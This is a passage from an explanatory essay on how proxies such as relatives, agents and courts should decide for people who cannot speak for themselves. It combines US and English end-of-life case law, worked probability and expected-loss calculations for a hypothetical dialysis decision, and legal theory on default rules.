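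A person's general values can outweigh a specific statement that was based on a mistake. Graham notes that people often complete directives without understanding the treatments, and that the choices in a directive can contradict one another. A casual remark is similarly suspect if the speaker was misinformed about the treatment.

General evidence can even be enough on its own. Charles listed what a patient like Briggs might never have considered, including the minimally conscious state itself, the best recovery he could hope for, and how a brain injury might change his feelings about disability. Charles treated these gaps as important reasons for caution, but he was still sure because he had heard from people who knew Briggs well and had reached the same view in different ways and at different speeds.

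**Casual versus considered remarks.** When Karen Quinlan's father asked for permission to stop her treatment in 1976, witnesses recalled her distaste for prolonging life by extraordinary means. The Center for Practical Bioethics' *Case Study* reports that the court dismissed these remarks as remote and impersonal. Nine years later, in *Conroy*, the same court admitted that it had been wrong not to consider them. Considering them is the better approach, because although a casual remark may have a ratio of only 1.2, a proxy who discards every such remark can lose a lot of evidence.

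Hilda Peter and Nancy Jobes had both talked to friends about life support, and the New Jersey court decided their cases on the same day. It found clear and convincing proof of Peter's wishes but said that Jobes had not expressed hers adequately. Nine people gave reliable accounts of Peter's views, and she had also given Eberhard Johanning, the friend she lived with, authority over her medical care and told him to refuse treatment in a situation like this one. Someone who tells her chosen proxy what to do expects him to act on it, so she has more reason to mean what she says than someone commenting on the news, who doesn't expect to be held to it.

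### When the past and present person disagree

Some conflicts would remain even if the proxy knew all the facts. Suppose a professor who always said that she would rather die than live with dementia now has it and spends cheerful days singing. When she gets pneumonia, her son has to decide whether doctors should treat it. He knows exactly what she used to think, and he can see that she enjoys her life. He still needs to know whether her earlier view or her present enjoyment should govern the decision.

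The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in *Life's Dominion* (1993), sided with the professor as she was before her dementia. As Graham explains his view, we should follow her past decision because it expresses her autonomy, and she has made no later autonomous decision to replace it. This argument doesn't depend on the decision being good evidence of her present interests, so the son can't answer Dworkin by pointing out how happy she looks. Dworkin also thought that following the decision would usually be better for her. He distinguished experiential interests, such as the pleasure of singing, from critical interests, which concern what a person thinks makes her life a good one. He held that her critical interests survive the dementia and matter more than her pleasures.

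Agnieszka Jaworska uses a different test from Dworkin's, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. His combines the ability to value things with the ability to act on those values in a complicated world, and dementia can destroy the second long before the first. A woman who once prized her independence may stop caring about it but still value her ties to her family. Jaworska holds that these present values have authority and that the proxy's job includes helping the woman act on them.

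Rebecca Dresser rejects more of Dworkin's view. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), she argued that people who plan for dementia often know little about what living with it will be like, and that many people live a day at a time without trying to give their lives a coherent shape. She would have decision-makers attend to the patient as they are now.

Dworkin's appeal to autonomy is strongest if the professor wrote an informed refusal and foresaw that she might be content, and much weaker if her instructions are silent. If she only made remarks, her son has no past decision to honour. He would have to construct one and use it to override contentment he can see. The argument from her critical interests still applies, but he must know those interests well to rely on it. A proxy without a clear refusal should therefore give the patient's present enjoyment more weight than a proxy who has one.

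*Briggs* is a hard case for this view. In the best realistic outcome, Briggs would be happy but would need care around the clock. He would be able to choose the colour of his T-shirt but not make complex decisions, and he would have no insight into what he used to value. Charles recalled Briggs's wife and mother to ask them about this outcome, and still followed the values Briggs used to hold. However, Briggs's future happiness was only a possibility, and at the time he was having spasms that were probably painful. Section 4(6) doesn't rank past and present wishes.

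### Adding up the evidence about Anna

Anna's sister faces no such conflict and can go back to weighing the evidence. After the doctor's note about Anna's dread of machines, the odds that Anna would refuse dialysis were 2:1. The sister judges that women who would refuse dialysis are twice as likely to have said what Anna said at lunch as women who would accept it. She doesn't set this ratio higher because Anna complained about the timetable of everything she joined. She also judges that women who would accept dialysis are three times as likely to have gone through with the chemotherapy, which gives a ratio of 1/3 for refusal.

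odds before = 2 : 1

after the remark = (2 × 2) : 1 = 4 : 1

after the chemotherapy = 4 : (1 × 3) = 4 : 3

probability of refusal = 4 / 7 ≈ 0.57

Among 360 hypothetical women who refused ventilation because they dreaded machines, 240 would refuse dialysis and 120 would accept it. Half of the refusers (120) and a quarter of the accepters (30) have made a remark like Anna's. Among the women who made such a remark, a fifth of the refusers (24) and three fifths of the accepters (18) went through hard chemotherapy. That leaves 42 women like Anna, 24 of whom would refuse dialysis.

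The friend remembers the lunch as well. Anna made the remark only once, so the friend's account can only reassure the sister that she remembers it correctly. That might justify raising the remark's ratio from 2 to 2.2, which would make the probability 0.59. If the sister instead treated the friend's account as a new piece of evidence with its own ratio of 2, she would mistakenly raise the odds to 8:3 and the probability to 0.73.

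### How sure does she need to be?

Whether 0.57 is enough to refuse dialysis depends on how bad each mistake would be. If the sister withholds dialysis that Anna would have accepted, Anna loses a life she wanted. If the sister starts dialysis that Anna would have refused, Anna undergoes treatment she didn't want, at least until someone stops it. Suppose wrongly withholding dialysis is twice as bad as wrongly giving it, so the harms are 2 and 1, and let p be the probability that Anna would refuse.

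expected cost of withholding = 2 × (1 − p)

expected cost of giving = 1 × p

Withholding dialysis has the lower expected loss when 2 × (1 − p) is less than p, which means when p is above the decision threshold of 2/3. At 0.57, the expected loss is 0.86 for withholding and 0.57 for giving, so the sister should start dialysis. At 0.73, the figures are 0.55 and 0.73, so she should withhold it. Counting one lunch twice would have reversed the decision by raising p from 0.57 to 0.73, and Anna would have died as a result.

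If wrongly withholding is k times as bad as wrongly giving, the threshold for withholding is k / (k + 1). It is 0.50 if the mistakes are equally bad, 0.80 if wrongly withholding is four times as bad, and 0.90 if it is nine times as bad.

The sister should base k on Anna's values as far as she can. If she bases it on her own dread of losing Anna, her preference will affect the threshold even though she kept it out of the probability. If Anna feared being kept alive against her will as much as dying too soon, k is 1, the threshold is 0.50, and a probability of 0.57 favours withholding. The answer changes when k falls below 4/3, so the sister has as much reason to ask people how Anna compared these two outcomes as to ask what she thought of dialysis. In her directive, Anna refused ventilation even though doing so could shorten her life. This shows that she didn't think death was the worst outcome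 in every case, but it doesn't give a figure for k.

### Clear and convincing evidence

Some American courts allow a proxy to refuse life-sustaining treatment only if there is "clear and convincing" evidence that the patient would have refused it, and they apply this standard to everyone. It is stricter than the usual civil standard, under which a claim only has to be more likely than not. In *Jobes* the New Jersey court described it as evidence that produces a "firm belief or conviction" without hesitancy. The courts don't attach a number to it, but a probability of 0.57 would almost certainly be too low.

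Such evidence can be sufficient even when it is contradicted. In *Jobes*, four specialists testified that the patient was in a vegetative state, while two experts for the nursing home thought she had some awareness. The court still found the diagnosis clear and convincing. The nursing home's experts had each seen her once, for about ninety minutes, and the other specialists had spent more time with her. The court gave special weight to the doctor who had spent the longest with her and whom the most disinterested parties had hired. Evidence that nobody disputes can still be too weak.

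Casual remarks have often failed this standard. In *O'Connor* (1988), New York's highest court considered the case of a 77-year-old woman who could no longer swallow properly after several strokes. She had worked in a hospital and had told her daughters and a colleague over the years that she wouldn't want artificial means to keep her alive. The court thought she might only have been reacting to the deaths she had seen, and let the hospital insert a feeding tube. Nancy Cruzan, who was in a vegetative state, had told a housemate she wouldn't want to live unless she could be at least halfway normal. In *Cruzan* (1990), the United States Supreme Court held by five votes to four that Missouri could require clear and convincing evidence of her wishes before letting her parents stop her feeding. In *Wendland* (2001), the patient had severe brain damage but was conscious and could follow simple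 commands. His wife recalled him saying, when her father was on a respirator, that he would never want to live like that. His mother opposed removing his feeding tube, and California's Supreme Court found the evidence insufficient.

In *Cruzan*, the majority argued that a mistaken decision to continue treatment can be corrected if new evidence or a new therapy appears, while a mistaken decision to stop can't be undone. New evidence did appear when former colleagues of Cruzan's came forward with further recollections, and a Missouri judge allowed her parents to stop the feeding at the end of the year. A strict standard also protects patients whose relatives are tired, stand to inherit, or sincerely mistake their own wishes for the patient's. Courts have difficulty detecting these motives, so demanding more evidence from everyone may be safer.

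Justice Brennan replied in dissent that a mistake in either direction is irrevocable for the patient. Someone who dreaded ending her life in that condition doesn't get those years back. The standard also discounts what people told their families, which is the ordinary way to express such wishes, so it will often impose treatment they would have refused. If a court in effect requires a probability of 0.80, it treats wrongly stopping treatment as four times as bad as wrongly continuing it, whether or not the patient would have agreed.

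In *Conroy*, a New Jersey court required less evidence of a patient's wishes when she had less to lose by dying. A proxy could refuse treatment if the patient would clearly have refused it. If there was only "some trustworthy evidence" of this, the burdens of her continued life also had to outweigh its benefits. With no such evidence, the burdens had to outweigh the benefits markedly, and her pain had to be so severe that treating her would be inhumane. The calculation about Anna is similar, because the threshold for letting her die also falls as she has less to lose. One judge, Alan Handler, objected that the court measured burdens almost entirely by pain, though people also care about dignity and privacy.

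The same reasoning explains the court's treatment of vegetative patients, who can experience neither benefits nor burdens. In *Peter*, the Supreme Court of New Jersey said that if doctors confirm the prognosis, those deciding for such a patient need only "render their best judgment" of what she would want. This allowed Nancy Jobes's family to decide for her even though her own remarks were not clear proof of her wishes. New York also moved away from *O'Connor* with a 2010 statute that lets surrogates for patients in hospitals and nursing homes decide by the patient's wishes or, if nobody can reasonably determine them, by her best interests.

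A strict rule makes most sense where a court can't tell whether to trust the person asking. *Wendland* was limited to court-appointed conservators and didn't cover proxies whom patients had chosen. Anna chose her sister, which is a reason to trust her sister to weigh weaker evidence. Her sister still shouldn't trust herself completely. If her estimate always comes out slightly in favor of what she hoped for, she should ask their brother to make his own before she tells him hers.

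### Isn't this false precision?

The sister made up the ratios of 2 and 1/3, the starting odds are based on another guess, and nobody counted 360 women. A critic could say that "0.57" makes her hunch look like a measurement, and that the brother will find a number harder to question than an admission that she isn't sure.

The critic is right that the second decimal place is meaningless. If the ratio for the remark could reasonably be anywhere from 1.5 to 3, and the ratio for the chemotherapy anywhere from 1/5 to 1/2, the probability of refusal is between 0.38 and 0.75. That range includes the threshold, so the decision is closer than 0.57 suggests, and the sister should tell the family this.

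But she has to decide with or without numbers, and a judgment made "on balance" would rest on the same guesses in a form that nobody could check. Writing them down also shows that she needs little precision. Her starting odds of 2:1 were exactly at the threshold. If she accepts those odds and the weights of 2 and 1 for the two possible mistakes, she only has to judge whether the chemotherapy is stronger evidence about Anna than the remark is. If it is, she should start dialysis. Her brother can dispute that judgment without knowing probability theory, perhaps by pointing out that the chemotherapy had an end date.

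She can test the starting point in the same way. If she gave the doctor's note a ratio of 4 instead of 3, the final probability would be 0.64, still below the threshold. The answer is more sensitive to the cost ratio, where a modest change would reverse it.

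## When should the proxy ask, wait or act?

Based on the last section's figures, starting dialysis is the best choice for Anna's sister, but its expected loss is still 0.57. She then learns that the doctor who ran Anna's chemotherapy once discussed dialysis with Anna, because some of the drugs can damage the kidneys. He is on a plane until morning, so she must decide whether to wait for him.

### What an answer is worth

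Evidence is worth getting only if it could change what the proxy does. If the sister would start dialysis whatever the doctor said, asking him wouldn't help her decide. If his answer could change her mind, it is worth the amount by which it lowers her expected loss, and she should accept up to that much in expense, delay and risk to Anna to get it.

Suppose the doctor is right 90% of the time, whether the patient would accept or refuse dialysis, and the sister hasn't already used anything he knows. Imagine 70 women with the same evidence about their wishes as Anna. Forty would refuse dialysis and 30 would accept it. The doctor reports 39 refusals, three of them wrongly, and 31 acceptances, four of them wrongly. The table uses the same weights as before, 1 for wrongly giving dialysis and 2 for wrongly withholding it.

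| | He reports a refusal (39 women) | He reports an acceptance (31 women) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give dialysis | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Withhold dialysis | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Do what he reports | 6 | 4 | 10 |

Without the doctor's answer, the sister has to choose one of the first two rows, which have losses of 0.57 and 0.86 per woman. With his answer, she can choose the act with the smaller loss in each column, for a total loss of 10, or 0.14 per woman. His answer therefore reduces the loss by 0.57 − 0.14 = 0.43 per woman, and she should wait for it if the loss from the delay is smaller than that.

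If Anna had a 10% chance of dying overnight without dialysis, waiting would add about 0.07 to the expected loss. Her death would carry the same expected loss as withholding dialysis, 0.86, instead of the 0.14 the sister could expect after hearing from the doctor, and a tenth of that difference is about 0.07. Waiting would still be better than deciding now and never asking.

The same calculation can show the sister which telephone calls are not worth making. If a cousin who is right 60% of the time predicts that Anna would refuse, the probability of refusal rises from 0.57 to 2/3, which is exactly the decision threshold. The sister would still have no reason to withhold dialysis, so the cousin's opinion is worth nothing here even though it is evidence. The opinions of two such cousins with independent information would together be worth about 0.07, because the probability would rise to 0.75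 if both predicted refusal. The word of a witness who was never wrong would be worth 0.57, the most that any evidence could be worth to the sister.

### Free evidence

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers expected utility. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, explains that Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. On one view of probability, a racehorse has one chance of winning given who its jockey is and another given everything known about the race, and both figures are correct relative to their evidence. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer to use the second figure when betting.

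The table contains the idea of Good's proof. In each column, the best act for that column does at least as well as the act the sister would have chosen without asking, so it also does at least as well when she adds the columns up. Let f(j, k) be what act j contributes to expected utility when the evidence turns out to be k. Then:

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

The left side is the expected utility of looking at the evidence before choosing, and the right side is the expected utility of choosing at once. They are equal only if one act is best, or tied for best, whatever the evidence turns out to be.

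Others had reached similar results before Good. Frank Ramsey proved one in a note he never published, and L. J. Savage proved another in 1954. Janina Hosiasson, a Polish logician, published a closely related argument in 1931. One of her examples is a photographer who can work only in fine weather and must decide whether to travel to a country town on Sunday. A forecast is useful to him only if a bad one would keep him at home.

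Good's result holds on average, so the evidence can still mislead in a particular case. Three of the 70 women would have accepted dialysis but don't get it because the doctor was wrong about them. They would have received it if nobody had asked him. Asking is still better overall because it spares 36 others a treatment they would have refused.

Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, set out what Good's proof assumes. The person maximises expected utility and, when she learns something, adopts the probabilities she had already assigned on the supposition that it was true. She must lose no money, time or opportunities by looking, and looking must not affect the facts that determine how well her choice turns out. An agent who asks a horse dealer whether prices will fall next week may break that condition, since the question could prompt the dealer to change his price. The proof also assumes that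 she becomes certain of what she learns. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the result to uncertain evidence, as when a bad telephone line leaves the sister only 80% sure the doctor said "wouldn't".

According to Good, the result also covers evidence a person already has, because looking up one's own records is a kind of observation. If the sister has a box of letters Anna sent her, she shouldn't leave it closed merely because she has made up her mind. Letters Anna sent to other people are different, because reading them would take away some of Anna's privacy.

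Ahmed and Salow argue that even free evidence can do harm. They imagine a clock with no markings and one hand, which can point in any of 60 directions. A glance tells you its position only to within one place. If it points to 53, you can tell only that it points to 52, 53 or 54. Two of those numbers are even, so you think an even number is twice as likely as an odd one and pay 60 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if the number is even. You lose, and the same thing happens wherever the hand points, so you would do better not to look. The example works only if you can't tell exactly which evidence the glance gave you, since otherwise you could work out the number. Ahmed and Salow admit that this is open to dispute.

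Proxies are more likely to go wrong in ordinary ways, such as forgetting things or thinking wishfully. Ahmed and Salow cite the economist John Geanakoplos, who showed that Good's result can also fail for people who do either. If the sister hears hope in whatever people tell her, each conversation will make her more confident without making her more accurate. Ahmed and Salow would replace "look before you leap" with the advice to make your act depend on the answer to a question. The sister can do this by telling her brother tonight what she will do if the doctor reports a refusal.

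### A treatment that can stop

As the majority argued in *Cruzan*, doctors can stop a treatment later, but nobody can undo a death. A time-limited trial uses this difference. Doctors give a treatment for an agreed period, with a stated aim, and then everyone decides again whether to continue.

Suppose one night of unwanted dialysis does a twentieth of the harm of continuing it indefinitely. The sister could start dialysis tonight and follow the doctor's answer in the morning. Among the 70 women, this adds 0.05 units of harm for each of the 36 refusers whose wishes the doctor reports correctly, which raises the total from 10 to 11.8.

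| What the sister does | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Withholds dialysis now | 0.86 |
| Starts dialysis and never reconsiders | 0.57 |
| Waits overnight without dialysis, then follows the doctor's answer | 0.21 |
| Starts dialysis tonight, then follows the doctor's answer | 0.17 |

If Anna could safely go without dialysis until morning, waiting would be slightly better, because it would spare her a night of treatment she may not have wanted. But waiting becomes more dangerous the longer the evidence takes to arrive.

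A trial may also let Anna answer for herself. Kidney failure can cloud the mind, so a few days of dialysis might help her wake. Her sister could then ask her instead of relying on the doctor's prediction.

A trial is reversible only if the people involved are willing to end it, and a family that has watched Anna's colour return may find it very hard to tell the doctors to stop. If there is a 30% chance that dialysis continues whatever the doctor reports, the expected loss rises from 0.17 to 0.29. The sister can reduce this risk by agreeing a date with the doctors in advance and writing down what would lead them to stop. The trial should also be short, because Anna can't get back time spent on a treatment she didn't want.

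None of this would justify a trial of long-term ventilation. Anna has refused that, and her sister may not authorize it just because doctors could later switch the ventilator off.

### When the principal can answer

An agent who can telephone his principal can get the best evidence of what the principal wants. The answer is also an instruction, so once the menagerie owner says "buy the pony", his agent no longer has to rely on a prediction. And asking respects the owner's right to decide, which even a perfect prediction would not do.

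DeMott doesn't conclude that an agent must always ask. The principal may be busy, may not want the agent to ask, or may never reply.

An agent should weigh the value of a busy principal's time against the expected loss from guessing wrong. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that the owner would want a pony, and reselling an unwanted one would lose £300. Asking would save an expected £30, which is worth a call that takes £5 of the owner's time. If he were equally sure about a £20 bag of feed, the call would save an expected £2, and he should just buy it. Asking about every bag could cost the owner more than the agent's mistakes would, and so could an AI agent's asking its user too many clarifying questions. The owner's agent might do better to save up the small questions, or to ask once how much he may spend without checking.

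If an owner says "don't ask me about feed," the agent should follow that instruction within reason, but he shouldn't assume it also covers selling the elephant.

Sometimes the opportunity will disappear before an answer can arrive. DeMott's example is a patrol that meets an unguarded enemy general. Suppose headquarters sent the patrol only to see whether a bridge was standing, and a reply by radio would take twenty minutes. The commander gave no orders about prisoners, but he would almost certainly want the general captured. The patrol would therefore learn little by asking him, and the general could escape during the wait.

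The case is harder if the commander told the patrol to stay hidden because an attack begins at dawn. Capturing the general might warn the enemy, so the patrol leader can no longer be confident what the commander wants. An answer from the commander would now be much more useful, but it would take just as long to arrive. If the general is about to leave, the patrol leader has to weigh the harm of losing him against the harm of exposing the attack.

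### "Unless I hear from you"

If the principal doesn't reply, the proxy must still decide what to do in the meantime. It can choose the default the principal would most likely want, or choose one because it is likely to prompt a reply.

Contract law contains defaults of both kinds. Elhauge notes in *Statutory Default Rules* (2008) that if a contract doesn't say when the buyer must pay, courts make payment due on delivery because they believe most parties would want that. In *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued that the law should sometimes set a default the parties would not want, which they called a penalty default. For example, American courts will supply a reasonable price if a contract for goods omits it, but they won't supply a missing quantity, and so they won't enforce the contract. Because the parties wouldn't want that result, the rule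 gives them a reason to write the quantity down, which is cheaper than having a court work it out later.

Elhauge, a law professor at Harvard, applies both methods to unclear statutes. In *Preference-Estimating Statutory Default Rules* (2002), he argues that judges should normally minimise the expected dissatisfaction of the preferences that the legislative process would turn into law. This can mean choosing a reading that is unlikely to match those preferences exactly. In his 2008 book, he imagines a statute with a right-wing reading that has a 40% chance of matching them, a left-wing reading with 35% and a moderate one with 25%. If a moderate result is one step from either extreme, and the extremes are two steps apart, the expected distance from what the legislature wants is 0.95 for the right-wing reading (0.35 × 2 + 0.25 × 1), 1.05 for the left-wing one and 0.75 for the moderate one.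 Similarly, a month's trial of dialysis can be the best choice for a patient even if lifelong dialysis and no dialysis are each more likely to be what the patient would have wanted.

When the legislature's preferences are too uncertain to estimate well, Elhauge thinks judges may choose a reading that will provoke the legislature to state them. One of his examples is the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal statute in the defendant's favour. Another is *Hamdan*, in which the United States Supreme Court read statutes in favour of prisoners at Guantanamo Bay. Because the prisoners had no political influence, Congress could be expected to override the decision, and when it did, it showed what trial rights it wanted them to have.

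According to *Preference-Eliciting Statutory Default Rules* (Elhauge, 2002), the method works only if the chosen reading is so much more likely to draw a response that this outweighs the weak evidence for another reading. Suppose the menagerie's weekly newspaper advertisement comes up for renewal while the owner is away, and the agent thinks it 60% likely that he would renew it. If the agent renews it against the owner's wishes, there is a 10% chance that the owner will spot the fee in his accounts. If the agent wrongly lets it lapse, there is an 80% chance that the owner, who reads the paper every week, will notice and object.

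uncorrected mistake after renewing = 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36

uncorrected mistake after letting it lapse = 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12

If both mistakes are equally bad and a week without the advertisement does little harm, the agent gets a better result by letting the advertisement lapse, even though the owner probably wants it renewed. But if the owner seldom sees the paper and the 80% falls to 30%, the second figure becomes 0.42 and the agent should renew.

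An agent who lets the advertisement lapse without telling the owner does something objectionable, even when the arithmetic comes out in favour of it. He probably lacks the authority, since he doesn't believe the owner wants it to lapse, and he is using an unwelcome result to force an answer. Suppose an employer has told his assistant to stop asking about flights, and she books him on one at five in the morning so that he will have to say when he likes to travel. She is still asking the question, and in a worse way than before.

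The agent can avoid most of this by writing, "I'll let the advertisement lapse on Friday unless I hear from you." The owner then knows what will happen and can prevent it by replying. A proxy may reasonably announce a default like this if the principal can answer in time and would suffer little harm if he didn't. If a mistake would be serious or permanent, the proxy should go back to its best estimate of what the principal wants, taking into account how bad each mistake would be.

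The principal also has to know what he wants. According to Consumer Law & Policy Blog's *Bar-Gill & Ben-Shahar Paper*, the legal scholars Oren Bar-Gill and Omri Ben-Shahar argue that consumers might not opt out of an inefficient default on a technical matter, because they know little about the rule and have only a crude preference. An unwelcome default then draws out no information, and the consumer is left with it.

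The same problem affects a possible defence of the "clear and convincing" standard. If courts continue treatment unless a patient left clear evidence against it, people who dread continued treatment have a reason to write their wishes down while they are well. But many people have probably never heard of the standard, and most American patients still have no advance directive. Even if the rule encourages some people to record their wishes, it can't prompt a patient who is already unconscious to do so.

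CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Autonomy Defaults in Contract Law* (2024) defends a different test, under which a default is justified to the extent that it helps people shape and reshape their own lives. An eliciting default could pass this test if it leads someone to make a choice he would otherwise have neglected, but it would do badly if he had good reasons to leave that choice to somebody else.

### Is doing nothing neutral?

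When a proxy can't reach the principal, doing nothing until the principal is available again can be a serious mistake, even if it feels safest. Posner (1986) gives an example in *Legal Formalism, Legal Realism, and the Interpretation of Statutes and the Constitution*. An enemy pillbox, a small fortified gun post, blocks the path of the platoon leading an attack. The platoon commander can attack it head-on or go round it to the left, and he radios his company commander to ask which. The reply begins "Go—" and the rest is garbled. He tries again but can't get through.

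Posner, a federal judge, thinks it would be irresponsible for the platoon commander to wait until the radio works. Either route would take him past the pillbox, and the company commander would surely rather he chose one than let the attack fail. The order began with "Go", so it could also have been "Go back". That is an unlikely answer to a question about which way to advance, but the platoon commander should take it more seriously if he has just seen the other platoons withdraw.

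Posner says the platoon commander should ask what his company commander would have wanted him to do if communications failed, which is different from guessing the missing words. Suppose the missing words were probably "straight ahead", but a frontal attack would be a disaster if the company commander had meant "left". The company commander might then prefer an officer who is out of contact to go left.

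Posner uses the story to argue that judges shouldn't refuse to apply a statute because it is unclear. Elhauge adds that until the legislature acts, the law is whatever the courts say it is, so a court that waits for clearer words has still chosen the rule that applies in the meantime.

Inaction is still often a good default. If an agent doesn't buy a horse, the owner keeps his money and can buy another horse next week. If the agent buys on a guess, he also exceeds his authority. These are good reasons for caution when the principal can decide later and loses little by the delay. They don't justify delay by the platoon commander, whose attack will fail while he waits.

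They don't help Anna's sister either. Starting dialysis means treating Anna without her consent, and withholding it means letting her die. Her sister has the authority to choose either, so both are choices she would be making. If she puts off the decision until the doctor lands, Anna goes without dialysis for the night and bears the risk. Given the figures above, the sister should ask the doctors to start dialysis tonight, agree on a time to review it, and phone the doctor in the morning.

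## What should the proxy do when the evidence runs out?

Suppose the doctor's plane lands and he remembers nothing about Anna and dialysis. Her sister has now heard from everyone and thinks Anna is equally likely to accept or refuse. An ambulance crew found the man in the next bed collapsed at a railway station. He had no phone or wallet, and his name is unknown. He will also die without dialysis.

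A default is what a proxy does when the evidence about the principal's wishes doesn't settle the matter. Anna's sister needs one because what she knows about Anna, though it is a great deal, doesn't favour either option. She only has to break a tie, and she may use her own judgement if Anna gave her that leeway. The man's doctors know nothing about what he wants, so they have to find a basis for the whole decision, and he didn't choose them to make it.

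A probability of one half doesn't settle what to do. With the weights used earlier, it is below the sister's threshold of 2/3, so she should start dialysis, but those weights were supposed to come from Anna's values. For the man from the station, both the probability and the weights have to come from somewhere else, so a default has to supply both.

### Best interests

When the evidence runs out, a proxy in medicine usually turns to the person's best interests. Sim and Wrigley (2026) explain in *Proxy consent to clinical research participation* that this standard rests on beneficence, the duty to do good, rather than on autonomy. A proxy can therefore use it for a newborn or for a man who never had the capacity to decide. The philosopher John Harris counts it as a strength that the proxy doesn't have to work out a choice nobody can observe.

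The proxy does have to know what is good for someone. On one account it is pleasant experience, on another it is getting what one wants, and on a third it is having certain things, such as friendship and knowledge, whether or not one wants them. If the man from the station will probably recover, all three favour dialysis unless he has some unusual wish. If he will survive with severe brain damage but enjoy his meals and the sunshine, the first account favours dialysis, the second depends on his wishes, which nobody knows, and the third depends on which goods he can still have.

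Sim and Wrigley point out that if a person's interests were simply whatever she preferred, the best interests standard would be the same as substituted judgment. It would then be useless as a default, because applying it would require the evidence that has run out. Preferences can still be evidence of what is good for someone, as they are in English law.

Section 4 of the Mental Capacity Act sets out a procedure for determining a person's best interests but doesn't define the term. Besides consulting others and considering the person's wishes, a decision-maker must ask whether he is likely to regain capacity and must help him take part in the decision as far as he can. She must not base her conclusion merely on his age or appearance. If the decision concerns life-sustaining treatment, she must not be motivated by a desire to bring about his death. In *Aintree v James* (2013), a hospital wanted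 permission to withhold several treatments, including kidney support, from a critically ill man. The Supreme Court held that decision-makers must look at a patient's welfare in the widest sense, social and psychological as well as medical, and ask what his own attitude to the treatment would probably be.

That approach works well for Anna, but for the man from the station it leaves the doctor little beyond the medical facts. A doctor who would hate dialysis himself may then decide that it is bad for the man. He can limit this by first listing effects that almost anyone would care about, such as pain, survival and the ability to recognise people. He should give a reason for anything he adds, and it should be one that another doctor could dispute.

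Sometimes the best-interests standard doesn't settle a decision even when the facts are clear. Sim and Wrigley discuss proxies deciding whether to enter a patient in a clinical trial. Researchers should run such a trial only if they have no prior reason to think one of its treatments is better than another, so a proxy usually can't expect joining to benefit the patient. But if proxies kept patients out for that reason as a general rule, they would be treating an inability to consent as a refusal, and most research on head injuries and dementia would end.

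The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for research, lets researchers recruit people who can't consent only if the study is likely to benefit them personally or involves minimal risk and burden. This limits the harm if the proxy guesses wrong, though it doesn't show what the person wants. Sim and Wrigley would let the proxy weigh several duties, including the duty to benefit others. They follow the philosopher W. D. Ross, who thought that no single principle settles every moral question. Conscientious people probably decide this way already. However, two proxies who weigh the duties differently will reach different answers, and Ross gives no ranking to settle their dispute.

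### What other people would want

The doctors could ask what a reasonable person would want in the man's position. This default is impartial, so he can't complain that they imposed their own preferences on him. But reasonable people disagree about dialysis. The standard can rule out some options, since hardly any reasonable person would refuse a week of antibiotics that would restore him to health. Often, though, it doesn't determine which of the remaining options the doctors should choose.

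Asking what most similar people choose gives an answer, as a statistical prediction does, and seems to minimize the number of mistakes, but the doctors also need to judge how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose that of 100 men like this one, 60 would refuse dialysis and 40 would accept it. Withholding dialysis from all of them would be wrong for 40, and giving it to all would be wrong for 60. If wrongly withholding it is twice as bad as wrongly giving it, and each wrongly given treatment counts as 1 unit of harm, withholding causes 80 units and giving causes 60. The doctors should then treat every such man, although most would have refused.

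A survey could cover the weights too. If most people said they feared unwanted treatment as much as an early death, the threshold would fall to one half and the doctors should withhold. Without such a survey, the doctors will probably use their own weights, and they should at least state them.

### Preserving life, or leaving things as they are

Preserving life and preserving the status quo are different defaults, though people often treat them as the same. If Anna is not yet on dialysis, preserving life means starting it, and preserving the status quo means withholding it. If a night doctor started dialysis before her sister arrived, both defaults mean continuing it. A proxy who preserves the status quo can therefore reach opposite decisions depending on who was on duty, which has nothing to do with Anna.

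Keeping things as they are works better for property. If the menagerie owner disappears, his agent should feed the animals, pay the keepers and sell nothing, so that the owner can resume his business where he left off. This is justified because it keeps the principal's options open, but it does so only where the existing state will last. Anna's kidneys have failed, so leaving them untreated will not keep her options open.

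Preserving life keeps options open for a while. It is a good default tonight for the man from the station, because the police may identify him tomorrow and his family may know what he wants. But if he never regains the capacity to decide and nobody comes, a measure the doctors adopted to gain time will become permanent without anyone having judged it right for him. The doctors should set a date on which they will stop relying on this default and decide what is best for him.

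### Mixing wishes with interests

Anna's sister can still use what she knows about Anna, even if it doesn't predict what Anna would have chosen. In a 2010 article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, Daniel Sulmasy, a physician and philosopher, and Lois Snyder proposed a standard they called substituted interests. Under this standard, relatives describe the patient as a person, including what she loved and how she dealt with earlier troubles. Doctors explain her condition and what treatment can do. Together they judge what would serve her interests, given her values, so the sister would not have to say what Anna would have decided.

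In *A Mixed Judgment Standard for Surrogate Decision Making*, the source of the case of the anxious philosopher Phil, Nathan Stout proposes that the proxy ask, "What would I decide if the patient's values were my own?" Phil's daughter imagines caring about his family and the life of the mind as he did, then makes up her own mind on that basis instead of choosing between the decisive younger Phil and the fearful older one. She has the doctors switch off the respirator.

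Stout bases this on Gary Watson's theory of free action. Watson distinguishes what a person judges worthwhile from what moves her to act, and holds that she acts freely when the two agree. They can conflict, as when an exhausted mother feels an urge to drown her screaming baby but sees nothing good in doing so. Stout argues that a patient who has lost capacity can no longer be moved to decide, although others may still know what she judged worthwhile, and that the proxy supplies the missing motivation. He accepts that the resulting decision isn't strictly the patient's own and calls it "dyonomous", meaning that it belongs to two people.

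Stout says nobody has tested whether his standard leads to different decisions from substituted judgment, and he doesn't expect drastic differences. If Anna had valued her independence above everything else, substituted judgment and these other standards would all lead her sister to refuse lifelong dialysis. The decisions differ when a patient would have chosen against her own values, as the woman who regretted her phobia of needles would have.

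They also differ when the patient's values conflict, as Anna's independence and her love for her nephew may have done. Stout thinks the mixed standard has an advantage over the endorsed life approach in such cases, because the proxy can weigh the competing values for herself. But if Anna's cautious sister and adventurous brother both adopted Anna's values, they could still decide differently. Under the mixed standard, the decision would then depend on the proxy's temperament. That is easier to defend when the proxy is Anna's sister, whom Anna chose, than when it is a relative appointed by law.

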